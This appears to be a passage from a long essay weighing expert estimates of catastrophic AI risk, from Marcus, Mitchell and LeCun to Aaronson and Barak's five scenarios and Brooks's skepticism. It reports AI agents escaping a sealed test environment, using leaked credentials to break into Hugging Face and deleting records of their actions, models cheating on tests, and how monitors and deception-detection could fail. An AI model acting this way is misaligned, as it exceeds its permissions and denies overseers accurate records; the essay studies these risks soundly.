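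In his view, the damage a system can do depends less on its intelligence than on its power, which often depends on what it can access. He gave the example of an idiot with the nuclear codes, who could destroy the world. He also described how terrorists and propagandists might use language models to cause a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than the Covid-19 virus. He wrote that many people could die even if humanity survived. He had mentioned a 1% chance on Twitter, but explained that this was only a thought experiment and that nobody knew the real figure, except that it wasn't zero.

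Marcus thought later dangers mattered as well as present ones. He called language models a dress rehearsal for machines that might be harder to control. He objected to ranking the risks, pointing out that people should keep working on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer. In May 2023 he said that superior AI, when it eventually came, might seriously threaten humanity, according to The Good Fight's *Will Humanity Survive AI?* (2023).

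He nevertheless declined to sign that month's one-sentence statement on extinction, although in March he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) quotes him asking why people who really believed in an existential risk were working on the technology.

### From under 1% to 3%

In his May 2025 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, Marcus argued that p(doom) was below 1%. He thought AI might kill some people but not all, because humans are genetically diverse, resourceful and spread across the planet. He considered a catastrophe likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely."

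Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus raised his figure to "maybe 3%" because of Elon Musk. At the July 9 launch of Grok 4, a new model from his company xAI, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the alternative and would at least like to be alive to see it. The company then struggled for days to stop Grok from producing antisemitic abuse. xAI blamed a few small changes, and Marcus inferred that it aligned its models by trial and error.

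Musk seemed to Marcus to have everything someone would need to "really screw up the planet." Marcus's list included influence over governments and the flow of information, devoted followers, a wish for military contracts, a taste for risk, and an AI that had a great deal of power but was "not necessarily very smart." Musk hoped to build billions of robots, the US Defense Department had begun using Grok, and almost no regulation applied to any of this.

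Nothing on that list requires AGI, and Marcus wrote that Grok was a long way from it. His figure at least tripled because he raised P(catastrophe given no AGI) in the formula. He did not change what he expected language models to achieve.

The 3% is hard to use as a forecast, though. It has no date, and the event it refers to changes from literal human extinction at the start of the essay to "significant harm to the world" at the end. Much of the increase also depends on Musk's character and influence, and Marcus noted that Musk's political capital was shrinking and that he had almost no chance of having a billion robots within the decade. The estimate tripled in a month because of news about Musk and could fall as quickly.

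### Does a hostile superintelligence mean extinction?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that even if machines wanted to take over the world, they were superintelligent and nobody could simply unplug them, someone would still have to explain how that motive and intellect would lead to the death of every person. He thinks the first assumption is false and will stay false for some time, and that the second is false today but "presumably true eventually."

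He says he has never seen anyone do this well. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt, but he thinks its account of how the killing would happen is weak. He also complains that such authors imagine a war between people and machines without knowing anything about how wars work.

Marcus is right that killing everyone is far harder than killing most people. A pathogen or a nuclear war would probably leave survivors somewhere, which is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe. Nobody knows whether any feasible plan would kill everyone. A common reply to Marcus is that one can predict losing to a much stronger chess player without predicting the moves, but this assumes that such a plan exists.

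The comparison with war is less convincing, because a species can die out without one. In an interview with The Hub (2023), Max Tegmark pointed out that humans usually drove other species extinct as a by-product of something else, such as cutting down a rainforest for money. Living all over the planet would not protect people from a global change, like the loss of oxygen in Russell's example. However, machines would need enormous industrial capacity to cause such a change, and could hardly acquire it by 2030. Marcus's argument is therefore much stronger for the date in his headline than for later in the century.

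It also covers only extinction. Machines that took permanent control but left people alive would still have caused an existential catastrophe in the broad sense, and the case for that risk doesn't require explaining how they could kill everyone. Russell's comparison with gorillas fits this outcome, since gorillas still exist but humans control their future.

Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks. In another post, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he called Coxon's account of the thinking inside the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)" and said they disagreed about timing and about what AI was likely to do soon.

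### Has alarm enriched the companies?

Marcus also holds that, over a decade, people who warn of extinction have made the leading companies they fear richer and more powerful. He writes that venture capitalists invest billions more each time someone announces that AI will kill everyone, and he considers the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the related charge that such warnings can also advertise the technology's extraordinary power.

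Marcus takes the statements by Coxon and Hubinger as good evidence that many insiders at the companies believe what they say, and he finds it terrifying that they have persuaded themselves to carry on.

He offers no evidence that the warnings brought in the money. Investors could see that the products were improving and that customers were paying for them, which would have attracted billions without the warnings. The companies' origins support him better, because the founders of OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021 were partly motivated by fear of what would happen if less careful people built powerful AI first. But whether fear of a catastrophe helped these companies start or raise money has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

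### A false report and a forecast of deaths

Marcus played down the risk of extinction from AI, but at the same time he warned that AI could cause a war. On September 18, Marcus (2026), in *The real reason Trump is standing behind AI*, cited a reporter's account of an intelligence report written with the help of AI. The report had prompted the US military to rush to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that supposedly carried parts for a nuclear weapons program. According to the reporter, the AI had made this up, and the mistake "almost started a war." Marcus reminded readers that he had told the Senate in 2023 that false information from AI might cause an accidental war.

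This is the best illustration so far of Ben's 4.5%. The system only had to be wrong where people trusted it. It didn't have to be clever or have goals, and nobody had to misuse it. Still, in a near miss, either safeguards or luck prevented the harm, and we can't tell which from one incident.

On September 29, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, Marcus said that self-regulation was not enough (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). In October he went further, predicting that AI would lead to deaths and calling the White House's safety framework insufficient (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026). His prediction is very likely to prove right, since a self-driving test car already killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but it leaves open how many people will die.

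### Mitchell at the Munk Debate

Mitchell and Yann LeCun argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat at the Munk Debate in Toronto on June 22, 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Tegmark argued for it.

Mitchell considered the risk negligible. She expected AI to remain below human level for a long time, and recalled that researchers in the 1960s had also thought human-level machines were close. She said that computers have no will of their own, and repeated her view that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people want. She did not expect AI to make threats from malicious people much worse. She called fears of extinction ungrounded speculation that drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

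The mistaken optimism of the 1960s is a fair reason to distrust confident forecasts of AGI, but Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" is as good a reason to distrust confident denials. Her claim about malicious people matters more for the formula, because that is where Ann and Ben differ.

LeCun took the same side of the motion for different reasons. He told The Hub before the debate that human-level AI would come, and that making it safe was an engineering problem like making jet engines safe. He called language models "intrinsically unsafe," but this didn't worry him because he thought they lacked essential components of human-level intelligence, and he bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years.

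LeCun's doubts about language models reassured him only because he expected people to abandon them within five years. About 18 months of that period remain, and the most capable systems are still built around language models. If companies reach human-level AI this way, LeCun's own premises imply that it will be unsafe.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience accepted the motion that AI poses an existential threat. The voting system failed at the end, so the organizers collected the final votes by email. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience had changed their minds, which would leave support at 64% or more, though an early account put it at 61%. In both accounts, support for LeCun and Mitchell's side rose slightly, but most of the audience still accepted the motion.

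Mitchell's more recent work is mainly about what AI systems can do. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public lecture at Princeton, she and Arvind Narayanan discussed her example of asking ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant. It drew one with an elephant and told her there was none. Narayanan explained that the chatbot and the image generator were separate programs, so the chatbot had no access to the picture. The failure illustrates unreliability well, but it is weak evidence about long-term limits because a company can fix it by giving the chatbot the picture as input.

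Neither the lecture nor her 2025 study of abstract puzzles estimates the chance of extinction, so they don't show whether she would still call it negligible.

### Does weak AI limit misuse?

Mitchell thinks AI would not add much to existing threats, apparently because it is weaker than people. But a criminal needs only a system that is very good at a single dangerous task, not one that matches people at nearly everything. AI has become very good at computer intrusion. By late 2026 the leading models could find serious flaws in widely used software and break into realistic test networks without human help.

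An accident in the summer of 2026 showed the same abilities outside a test. Brangham and Norris, in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be sealed and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some tried to delete the records of their actions. One agent's output described its use of leaked credentials as "arguably unauthorized," but OpenAI did not act on the warning signs.

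Marcus told PBS that the agents were "not actually that smart." He said you can't just tell them not to steal credentials and expect them to understand. He thought they were dangerous because there were so many of them and because their developers had made them keep trying until something worked. He was at least as critical of OpenAI's monitoring, which he considered below the normal standard in cybersecurity. For Marcus, the incident fits with doubts about language models, since a system that understood the rule might have followed it.

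Repetition matters because an agent with only a 1% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. In practice the attempts aren't fully independent, because a network without a flaw will resist every attack. But an attacker can move on to another network, and usually loses very little by failing.

Making a pathogen is different because each attempt requires laboratory work, takes weeks and might expose the people involved. With the same 1% chance and only five attempts, the group would succeed about 5% of the time. An AI's unreliability therefore protects people from misuse mainly where attempts are slow and expensive, and offers little protection where a computer can make thousands of attempts and check each result immediately.

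LeCun responds to the problem of misuse by arguing that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI. Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before criminals attack. But OpenAI was one of the best-funded companies in the field, and its agents still broke into another company because OpenAI's staff weren't watching closely enough. In biology, defenders also need more time than attackers, since releasing a pathogen may take an afternoon, while making and distributing a vaccine takes months.

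This evidence makes Ann's 0.1% look too low, at least if she got it by assuming that weak AI can't do serious harm. But it doesn't establish Ben's 5%. Break-ins are much less severe than mass death, and how much less depends on how many deaths Ben has in mind. If he means a billion deaths, his total of 5.5% by 2035 is higher than the figure the forecasters in Philip Tetlock's project gave even for 2050. If he means a million, he and the forecasters could both be right.

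### What a forecast for 2035 says about 2100

A low estimate of the risk over the next few years doesn't imply a low estimate overall, though people often treat it as if it did. Suppose Ann thinks language models won't lead to AGI but expects researchers to find something better, and puts the chance of AGI by 2100 at 90%. If nothing else in her estimate changes, her overall risk of catastrophe rises from 1.1% to about 9%. She can keep it at 1.1% only if she thinks later AGI will be much safer, with about a 1.2% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 10%.

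If language models don't lead to AGI, the risk of catastrophe might be lower. Researchers would have longer to work on safety, governments could pass laws, and whatever replaces language models might be easier to understand. LeCun expects the replacement to be more controllable. But a different route to AGI isn't necessarily safer. Pearl also expects AGI to come from something other than a pure language model, and he still fears the result.

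Mitchell's position at the debate can be summarized as a claim that AI would remain subhuman "for a long time," but this gives no estimate for the century unless she says how long. Marcus distinguishes more clearly between the near term and the longer term. His headline is about 2030, and he accepts that superintelligence will presumably come. In July 2025 one of his reasons for calm was that people still had time to think and prepare. In September 2026 he wrote that no safety work funded by people worried about extinction had produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem. If he is right about that, AGI has become little safer in the time gained so far.

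## Scenario splits and small probabilities from theoretical computer scientists

*Five Worlds of AI*, published by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak in April 2023, describes five possible long-run futures of AI and gives each a whimsical name, without arguing about their odds. It follows a well-known 1995 paper in their own field, the theory of computation. In that paper, Russell Impagliazzo described and named five worlds we might be living in, depending on how hard certain mathematical problems are.

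### Three questions, five outcomes

The first question in their flowchart is whether progress in AI will soon stall. If it does, the outcome is AI-Fizzle, in which AI resembles nuclear power, useful but far short of its early promise, perhaps because reliable systems cost too much to run. If progress continues, the next question is whether civilization will recognizably continue, and the last is whether the result will be good.

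| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Civilization recognizably continues | Futurama | AI-Dystopia |
| Civilization becomes unrecognizable | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |

Futurama and AI-Dystopia have the same technology. In both, AI changes life as much as the industrial revolution did, and people use it as a tool. In Futurama, it reduces poverty, and most of the harm comes from careless or malicious people. In AI-Dystopia, governments and companies use it for surveillance, a tiny elite gets the wealth, and rulers no longer depend on people who might refuse an order. Aaronson and Barak admit that two observers could disagree about which of these worlds they were in.

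In the other two worlds, AI systems improve themselves without needing human data or hardware, and they pursue their own goals. In Singularia they treat people kindly, while in Paperclipalypse they kill everyone, either on purpose or as a side effect. The name Paperclipalypse comes from a standard example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

Impagliazzo's worlds depend on mathematical facts, so we already live in one of them but don't know which. The AI worlds also depend on what people do, and a society could move from one to another. Daniel Paleka, a reader, objected that the scheme sorts outcomes and not the situations that lead to them. He thought it gave no guidance on what to do, because two almost identical situations might end in different worlds after one person's decision.

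To reach Futurama, Aaronson and Barak wanted rules that would spread AI widely enough to prevent AI-Dystopia. They thought ordinary rules would delay Paperclipalypse by a few years at most, so they suggested that people might concentrate on the other scenarios, however likely Paperclipalypse was. This advice depends on their assumption that machines would strike suddenly, with no smaller accidents beforehand to raise the alarm. If the danger grows slowly, ordinary measures such as incident reporting could help a great deal.

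### Multiplying along a path

Aaronson and Barak declined to give probabilities, but their chart makes it easy for others to try. Someone might put the chance that progress continues at 0.8, the chance that civilization then becomes unrecognizable at 0.3, and the chance that this goes badly at 0.1. The chance of Paperclipalypse is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 2.4%. Other inputs, all equally invented, give very different answers:

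| Progress continues | Civilization becomes unrecognizable | It goes badly | Paperclipalypse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 21.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 51.3% |

Doubts about whether progress will continue have little effect on the total, because raising the probability of continued progress from 0.8 to 1 would increase it by only a quarter. The chance that things go badly matters far more. One reader argued that without a lot of alignment work, nearly all the unrecognizable worlds would be Paperclipalypse, since a self-improving machine has many more ways to end up with goals unlike ours than with goals like ours.

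Aaronson replied that this makes sense only if we imagine drawing a superintelligence more or less at random from all possible ones. He compared this to a familiar mistake in complexity theory. A random Boolean function, which assigns a yes or a no at random to each string of zeros and ones, has many properties that almost all the functions people care about lack. He thought the machines people build would be just as atypical, so random sampling is no guide to them. That is a good reason to distrust the 0.9, but it doesn't support 0.1 either, and Aaronson said it leaves us not knowing.

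The total also depends on what counts as doom. People in Singularia live well but no longer control their future, and if that loss is permanent, it is an existential catastrophe under the broad definition. With the inputs that gave 2.4% for Paperclipalypse, the chance of an existential catastrophe is then 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, excluding any permanent AI-Dystopia.

Aaronson and Barak disagree about whether such a future would be good. In a 2026 talk to MIT students, *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, Aaronson described a single super-AI that meets everyone's material needs and stops people from harming one another or building a rival to it. He would accept this "in a heartbeat," given the realistic alternatives. Barak wrote in July 2026 that a future controlled by AI, or by a few unelected people, would not be good even if everybody were well off.

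Others have assigned probabilities to the five worlds. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) had drawn 245 forecasters by August 2025. They gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%, which leaves about a quarter for everything else. The site will settle the question in 2050. Forecasters have little incentive to estimate the probability of Paperclipalypse accurately, because nobody would be left to collect points for predicting it.

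### What Aaronson's 2% referred to

Aaronson has used 2% for two things. One is his "Faust parameter," which he defined in *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post, as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02."

That was the risk he would accept, not his estimate of the actual risk. Someone with a Faust parameter of 2% should refuse the bargain if they think the risk is 10%, but could accept it if they think it is 0.1%. The bargain also guarantees the answers. If AI had only an even chance of finding them, the same person should accept a risk of at most about 1%.

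Aaronson's 2% is an extremely lax standard of acceptable risk compared with Russell's one chance in 100 million per year. Russell's figure adds up to about one in a million over a century, which is 20,000 times smaller than 2%. A reader called Aaronson's figure insane and asked whether he would bet his children's lives on those terms. Aaronson answered that the knowledge might let his children live for millions of years, or save them from whatever would otherwise have killed them. He added that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who is much more worried about AI than he is, considered 2% an acceptable or even low risk to take, but objected that the real risk was higher.

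Some readers had mistaken the Faust parameter for a forecast, and Mowshowitz asked why it was so low. Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* in March 2023 that his probability depended on how the question was phrased. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century, from nuclear war, climate change or anything else, at "way higher than 2%," and AI had not lowered it. He also expected AI to be involved somehow in any such catastrophe, because it would be involved in everything.

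He gave a figure of around 2% only for the narrower event that the race to build generative AI would play "a central causal role in the extinction of humanity." He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, so he favored continuing the research with extreme caution.

Each condition in that sentence lowers the probability. Here is how someone with a 20% estimate for all causes might arrive at 2%. Only the final 2% matches one of Aaronson's figures.

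| Event | Share of an earlier row | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from any cause | | 20% |
| The same, with AI playing some part | nine-tenths of all catastrophes | 18% |
| The same, with AI as a central cause | a quarter of all catastrophes | 5% |
| AI is a central cause and everyone dies | two-fifths of the row above | 2% |

This person could truthfully answer 20%, 18%, 5% or 2% when asked about AI and the end of civilization. The word "central" leaves room for argument too. If a leader started a nuclear war because of a false report written by an AI system, historians could blame the software, the leader or the existence of the weapons. Aaronson expected this kind of dispute. He imagined survivors around a fire, still arguing about how much AI had to do with the cataclysm. (Since there are survivors, that scene would not count toward his 2%.)

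Other people thought even a small probability was too high for something that had never happened. In a comment on *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*, a 2023 post, one reader said that AI doom had "measure zero," meaning zero probability, because nobody had presented real evidence for it. Aaronson answered that one can always find "no evidence" for a new possibility by comparing it only with things exactly like it. People once ruled out powered flight because every machine had failed, and they dismissed birds as too different. He pointed out that more intelligent species have displaced less intelligent ones. These examples rule out an estimate of zero, but they don't show whether 2% is too high or too low.

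### Does learning improve goals?

Aaronson was calmer than Yudkowsky in 2023 partly because he doubted the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Orthogonal lines are at right angles, so moving along one makes no progress along the other. Aaronson instead offered a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", in which intelligence and good goals are far from the same thing, but a mind that learns more will tend to end up with somewhat better goals.

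He accepted that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips could exist, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thought minds rarely end up that way unless something has separated their intelligence from their goals. He credited education with widening people's sympathies and helping to end slavery. His largest example was the Second World War, in which he argued that the Allies had better scientists than the Nazis partly because the more moral side attracted the more thoughtful people.

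Yudkowsky replied in the comments that all of this evidence comes from humans, who share most of their emotions and much of their culture. Learning may lead them to similar values because they start from similar places. A paperclip maximizer could also reflect on its goals, but it starts from a different place and might find no reason to change them.

Aaronson answered that his claim was about the minds people are likely to build, not about every possible mind. He expected these to be machines that learn what the world is like and what they ought to do from the same material. When another reader asked why analogies with people should make him confident, he said he was far from confident. The analogies only lowered his probability that AI would destroy the world to the point where he couldn't say whether it was larger or smaller than his probability that AI would save it.

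The history is weak evidence even about people. Readers reminded Aaronson that the great chemist Fritz Haber developed chemical weapons for Germany in the First World War, and that the Red Army, which did most of the fighting against the Nazis, served a dictator who purged intellectuals. The Allies needed Stalin to win, so their victory is a poor test of whether virtue attracts talent.

His point about learning machines is stronger, and it resembles Mitchell's. Language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, since both are in the text they learn from. But Russell's distinction between understanding a value and acting on it still applies, and the model that OpenAI scrapped in 2026 for deceptiveness had also learned from human text. Even if Aaronson is right about the tendency, it may not reduce the risk enough. If learning halves the chance of deadly goals, from 10% to 5%,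 the probability of extinction on the illustrative path through the five worlds falls from 2.4% to 1.2%, which is still a serious risk.

### Barak's two doubts

In a comment on the same March 2023 post, Barak described one of his two main disagreements with people who expect doom. He saw no reason for a machine to be both superintelligent and devoted to a single goal, and said existing models did not behave that way. He added that if machines did stick to the objective people gave them, reducing the risk would be much easier. Russell would dispute this, since he fears a machine that sticks to a badly chosen objective.

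Yudkowsky answered the rest of the argument in the comments on the five worlds. He wrote that a machine could have thousands of desires, most of them easy to satisfy, but if a tenth of them called for using up the nearby galaxies and none required people to live happily, the result for us would be the same. Barak replied that these would still be remarkably strong goals. He added that people have learned to value other species, and that a machine unable to foresee the distant future would have reason to conserve humans in case they proved useful. Another reader observed that a small zoo or a store of DNA would be enough for that. This seems right, since such caution might save humanity from extinction but gives a machine no reason to leave people free.

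Barak also doubted that an AI system could deceive people by behaving perfectly for years while it waited for the moment to take over. He pointed out that AI systems did nothing perfectly. Ten years after their breakthrough in recognizing images, they still made embarrassing mistakes with pictures, despite training on vast numbers of them, and he saw no reason for them to be better at lying.

This is a good argument as long as slips are common and people recognize them. If a scheming model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing itself in each task, its chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a slip is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. But a slip may look like an ordinary error, and if people recognize only one slip in a hundred, the model has about a 90% chance of escaping discovery over those tasks.

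### What Barak has seen since

Barak now works on OpenAI's alignment team while teaching at Harvard. In online comments, he calls himself "obviously biased" by his job at OpenAI, though he also values being able to run his own experiments inside a lab.

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), on his blog Windows on Theory, he predicted that AGI would not arrive at a single moment and that no one brilliant idea would make it safe. He expected safety to come from many imperfect layers of protection. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he thought that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes. He was most encouraged that he saw no very significant scheming or collusion among models, which meant developers could use some models to monitor others.

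He developed this idea in July, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Current models show what he calls bounded misalignment. A model told to do X may cheat at X, or break a common-sense rule to get X done, but it doesn't pretend to do X while working toward an unrelated goal. So if developers assign a second copy of the model to report on the first, it will generally do that job. Barak wrote in a comment that developers regularly let one copy of a model supervise another, and that this works, even though a professor would never let a student supervise his twin brother's exam.

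The incidents of 2026 mostly fit this description. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying too hard to finish an assigned task. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat, as Barak would predict of a monitor with no agenda of its own. But some of the escaped agents also tried to delete their records, so an agent can hide things from people while pursuing the task they gave it. And a monitor helps little if nobody acts on the warning signs, as nobody did at OpenAI.

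Monitors can fail together without colluding. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of bad actions. If their mistakes were independent, three monitors would all miss only one bad action in a thousand. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all copies of the model share, about 5% of bad actions will get past any number of copies. Barak suggests varying the monitors' prompts, which helps only with blind spots that depend on the prompt.

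Evidence has since weakened one part of his 2023 argument about deception, that AI was too error-prone to carry out a long plan. In July 2026 he described an OpenAI model whose summarized reasoning on a single mathematical problem ran to 125 pages, and said the model could clearly conceive and execute long-term plans. His case now depends on models having no hidden goals, which is harder to check than whether they make mistakes.

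Barak acknowledges the objection that models may already be scheming too well for anyone to notice. He proposes monitoring them throughout training to catch the first clumsy attempts. A deeper problem, raised in a reply to his *A Non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that any AI people can safely test has no realistic chance of killing everyone, and can presumably tell. People need to know how a system will behave when it does have that chance, but they can't test that beforehand. Barak's evidence comes from systems that can be safely tested, so it supports trusting current monitors more than future ones.

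He has said he would change his mind if a model behaved in ways that could be explained only by it having the same long-term goals in every job it does. He would also change his mind if companies replaced their many separate agents with a single system that remembers everything and talks to everyone, since its parts could no longer check one another.

He also doubts that the current situation will last, because AI now helps to build its successors. If each generation is 10% less misaligned than the last, misalignment falls by about two-thirds over ten generations, but if each is 10% more misaligned, it more than doubles. Barak believes developers can achieve the decrease with enough work and investment, but calls this unproven. He said he could not fully rule out the scenario in *AI 2027*, in which each AI system helps to align the next until one of them betrays its makers.

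If AGI does turn out badly, however, he would guess at what he calls a "hot mess," in which many separate harms add up and nobody can point to one cause, rather than a machine takeover. This guess assumes a bad outcome and is not an estimate of how probable one is. Several of his other fears concern people, such as an elected government that uses AI to go after its opponents because software, unlike officials, will not leak or resign. In March he had called society's lack of preparation the worst news of all. He considered it the best argument for a pause in AI development, but he did not think a pause was feasible, or that governments would use the time well.

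### Aaronson's change of mind

Aaronson has moved further than Barak. Around 2008 he agreed with most of his colleagues that Yudkowsky's worries were comically premature. By February 2023 he was apologizing for having been too dismissive, and that spring he signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

In May 2025 he read a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and wrote about it in a post with the same title. He conceded that AI systems had already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and tampered with their own evaluations, as Yudkowsky had warned. He also conceded that the companies were racing one another and dropping safety commitments. He still doubted orthogonality "in the sense that will matter in practice," and he thought Yudkowsky and Soares had overlooked practical bottlenecks in their scenario, where self-replicating nanotechnology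 consumes the surface of the earth within days. But he was fully convinced that governments needed to be more cautious, and that citizens should press them if they were not.

Aaronson's two remaining doubts concern how AI might kill everyone, and neither is a reason to expect progress to stop. The events of 2026 changed his thinking most about progress. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled on September 15 that twenty years earlier, skeptical computer scientists, himself included, used to say they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and when AI solved the most famous open problems in mathematics. Both had now happened. He complained that people kept replacing such warning signs, which Etzioni calls canaries, with new ones, and insisted that anyone who had named these signs in 2006 was bound by them. He wrote that "Eliezer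 Yudkowsky was right" about the greatest challenge that civilization would face in our lifetimes.

It is fair to hold people to the warning signs they chose, but how much a sign should raise an estimate depends on how likely it was to appear even if no disaster followed. Suppose someone put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and was sure these signs would come first. Seeing them raises the estimate to about 2% if they were also 50% likely in a future without a catastrophe, and to about 9% if they were only 10% likely. Solving mathematical problems mainly shows that AI is powerful, which both Singularia and Paperclipalypse require. The escapes are more worrying evidence about behavior, though Aaronson noted in August that the agents had broken out only to cheat on tests people had given them, not for "strange goals of their own devising." Barak would call this behavior bounded misalignment.

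Aaronson gives no new probability in the September post, the May 2025 post or the MIT talk. We can't infer one from his praise of Yudkowsky either, because a danger can be civilization's greatest challenge whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 50%. He told the MIT students that his friends were "probably correct to be terrified," but he also described an enormous range of possible outcomes, some extremely good. In August he wrote that he didn't know whether this was literally our last year alive, but added, "I doubt it."

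## Rodney Brooks's skepticism and his public record of predictions

In 2026, while events were changing Aaronson's mind, Rodney Brooks argued that AI would spread as slowly as earlier technologies had. On August 1, a reader of his blog suggested that an invention might now become commonplace in ten years, whereas the car had taken fifty. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made about every technology in his post.

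Brooks's skepticism comes from putting robots to work in places that nobody had prepared for them. A company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into people's homes. *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* (2017) describes how four of the company's small robots opened doors inside the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 and sent back pictures of the dials, while people outside directed them. *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* ridicules a suggestion, attributed to Andrew Ng, that pedestrians should learn to behave predictably around self-driving cars. Brooks points out that if governments could change everyone's behavior, they could end road deaths today without self-driving cars.

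### Seven errors

Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, lists the mistakes that he thinks lie behind most hopes and fears about AI:

1. People overestimate what a technology will do soon and underestimate what it will do eventually.
2. They treat future technology as magic, with no limits that anyone could argue about.
3. They see a machine perform a task and credit it with the general competence of a person who can do the same.
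4. They assume that words such as "learn" mean the same for machines as for people.
5. They expect exponential growth to last.
6. They imagine, as films do, one astonishing machine arriving in a world that is otherwise unchanged.
7. They expect new technology to spread much faster than it does.

Brooks's most important argument is that people mistake an AI system's performance for competence. A person who can caption a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone could eat one. The image-labeling programs of 2017 could write the caption but couldn't answer either question. That year Brooks asked the makers of AlphaGo, which had beaten the world's best Go players on the standard 19-by-19 board, how it would have done on a 29-by-29 board. They laughed and told him that it would have failed even on an 18-by-18 board.

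The warning is still sound, since Mitchell's group found models that solve puzzles by the wrong rule. But the examples are out of date, because any leading chatbot can now answer the Frisbee questions. Brooks also wrote in 2017 that no program understood a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and he took this as a sign of how far away self-improving AI was. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says that coding assistants have made "real progress" in a "narrow use field." Even if coding is a narrow field, it is the one a self-improving AI would need most.

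Brooks's warning about exponentials comes from his years running MIT's AI laboratory, when he showed sponsors how much storage a $400 iPod had. That storage doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate the 2017 model would have held about 160,000 gigabytes, but the largest iPhone that year held 256. People could already carry all their music, so they stopped paying for more storage. Growth can also reach a physical limit, or turn out never to have been exponential.

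This is a good reason to expect any AI trend to end, but it doesn't help predict when. Gordon Moore projected that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling for ten years, and it kept doubling for fifty. A trend such as the doubling of the time horizons METR measures could transform the field long before it stops.

### What he says about hostile AI

Brooks believes that AGI is possible in principle, though he suspects people may not be clever enough to build it. He has more firmly rejected the idea of machines turning against people, mostly in 2017. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, he wrote that there would be "neither benevolent AI nor malevolent AI in the next few decades," meaning AI with any internal understanding of those terms. That September he wrote that a machine that overran the world to make paperclips could not exist "in any version of the real world," and that the idea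 of AI setting out to destroy people was "even wronger."

The version of the essay he published in *MIT Technology Review* in October has no time limit. According to Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), he listed AI that has "values different from ours and might try to destroy us" among the things that will not happen. He gave no probability in any of these statements. His two posts from the summer of 2026 are about deployment and don't mention extinction.

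Brooks argues against the paperclip machine that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. Mitchell later used the same argument against Russell. Russell's answer, that understanding is different from caring, also applies to Brooks. A machine also doesn't need a concept of malevolence to be dangerous, as Russell's coffee-fetching robot illustrates.

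Brooks also dismisses the search for mathematical proof that AI systems share human goals. He notes that people lived for thousands of years with horses, which are stronger than we are and have their own desires, and "had not a single theorem about horses." But people could control horses because people were more intelligent, and the worry about superintelligence is that AI would be more intelligent than people.

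Brooks's argument about films is better. He writes that less intelligent, belligerent machines would come long before a murderous superintelligence, and grumpy, annoying ones before those, so people would have time to adjust both the machines and the world around them. The incidents of 2026 fit his claim that less dangerous machines would come first, because AI agents broke rules and broke into another company without killing anybody. They are less reassuring about whether people would use that time to adjust, since OpenAI did not act on the warning signs.

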